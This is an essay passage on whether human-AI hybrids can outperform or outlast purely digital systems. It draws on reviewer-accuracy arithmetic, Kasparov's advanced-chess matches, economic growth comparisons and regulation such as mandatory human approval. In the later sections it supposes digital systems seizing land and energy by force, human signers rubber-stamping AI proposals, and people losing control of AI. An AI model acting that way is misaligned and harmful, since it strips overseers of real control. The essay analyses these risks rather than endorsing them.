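Suppose an AI gives the right answer with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its mistakes, but also wrongly changes a fraction *f* of its correct answers:

team accuracy = *a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

A reviewer who corrects half of an AI's mistakes and spoils 5% of its correct answers would raise accuracy to 86% if the AI is right 80% of the time, but lower it to about 93% if the AI is right 95% of the time. To improve on an AI that is right 99% of the time, a reviewer would have to be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

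Chess followed roughly this course. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov describes a 1998 match in which he and Veselin Topalov could both consult computers. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In an open tournament in 2005, human-computer teams beat even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners, two amateurs with three ordinary computers, had a better method for using their machines than the grandmasters did.

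Engines have since become far stronger than any human player, so a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. Correspondence players are still allowed to consult engines for days over each move, and nearly all the games in their recent world championship finals have been draws. This leaves little room for people to show any advantage, though the games may end this way partly because perfect play leads to a draw.

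Chess also has a fixed goal, so a person cannot help by choosing a better one. In medicine or politics, people disagree about what counts as a good result, and an AI's accuracy cannot settle that. A human reviewer can also be useful without raising accuracy if some mistakes are much worse than others. With the AI that is right 99% of the time, the reviewer described above would still be worth having if leaving a wrong answer uncorrected did more than about ten times as much harm as overturning a correct one.

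### Competition from purely digital systems

Systems without people in them could overtake hybrids even if hybrids are worth having. Suppose hybrids start with 99% of the economy and grow by 20% a year, while purely digital firms start with 1% and double every year. The digital firms would catch up in about nine years. Even if they grew by only 40% a year, they would catch up in about 30.

Similar pressure would exist inside each hybrid. A firm that cut its human share from 5% to 1% would raise its speed limit from 20 to 100. All the firms might prefer that everyone stay at 5%, but any firm that did so alone would lose business to the rest. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors already expect people to be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains. The same pressure could later compel them to hand over the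 decisions their augmented brains made.

Hybrids could fall behind digital firms and still survive. If they grew by 20% a year, they would be about five times richer after nine years, however fast the digital firms grew. They would be in serious trouble only if digital systems outbid them for land and energy, or took these by force. If the people in the hybrids also owned the digital systems, they would receive much of the gains from the faster growth.

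Laws could slow or prevent the shift by requiring human approval for certain decisions. Airlines must still carry two pilots, although software does much of the flying. This rule is easy to enforce because inspectors can check the cockpit when an aircraft lands. Digital work can move within seconds to a country with weaker rules, but the largest AI systems need huge data centres, which are hard to hide. A rule covering these data centres might work if the few countries with most of the chips agreed to it.

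Enforcing the rule would not guarantee real control. If a company had to get a signature for every major decision, it could hire people to sign whatever the AI proposed. Regulators would need to check that the signers sometimes refused, and that the AI obeyed when they did.

Shared interests might help too. If Pearce is right that digital systems feel nothing, everybody has a reason to prevent an economy that runs well but has no one left to enjoy it. That reason may win support for a law, but it would not stop a single company from removing people to save money. Digital systems that cared about people would probably leave room for slower minds without being forced to. Developers would then have the goodwill that Altman wants from merging, and people could choose whether to merge.

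### When a hybrid path could last

A hybrid could last if the living brain contributes something that the digital part cannot, or that people refuse to give up. If Pearce's theory of consciousness is right, consciousness is one such contribution, but it would not be enough by itself, because unconscious systems could still outcompete hybrids. The disadvantage of slow human thought would also have to be tolerable, which it might be if laws held everybody to similar limits, or if laboratory experiments and construction took so long that faster thinking helped little. And people would need to keep the power to change the system's goals.

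If digital minds can be conscious and a person can survive gradual replacement, the hybrid is more likely to be a passing stage, because each user would have good reasons to replace slow tissue with faster hardware and might lose nothing important by doing so. If digital minds cannot be conscious but competition is strong, the hybrid would also be temporary, and its end would be a disaster that nobody had chosen.

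There may be no hybrid path to superintelligence if AI reaches it before brain interfaces can do much more than carry commands. Some forecasts put superintelligence within a few years, whereas a large improvement in implants could take a decade or more. Bostrom's objection would also rule out a hybrid path, since upgrading enough of the brain to keep up with a machine may amount to building the machine. If people lost control of AI before better interfaces were available, they might have no opportunity to merge with it. Otherwise, they could ask a superintelligent AI to design the interfaces and then choose whether to merge with it.
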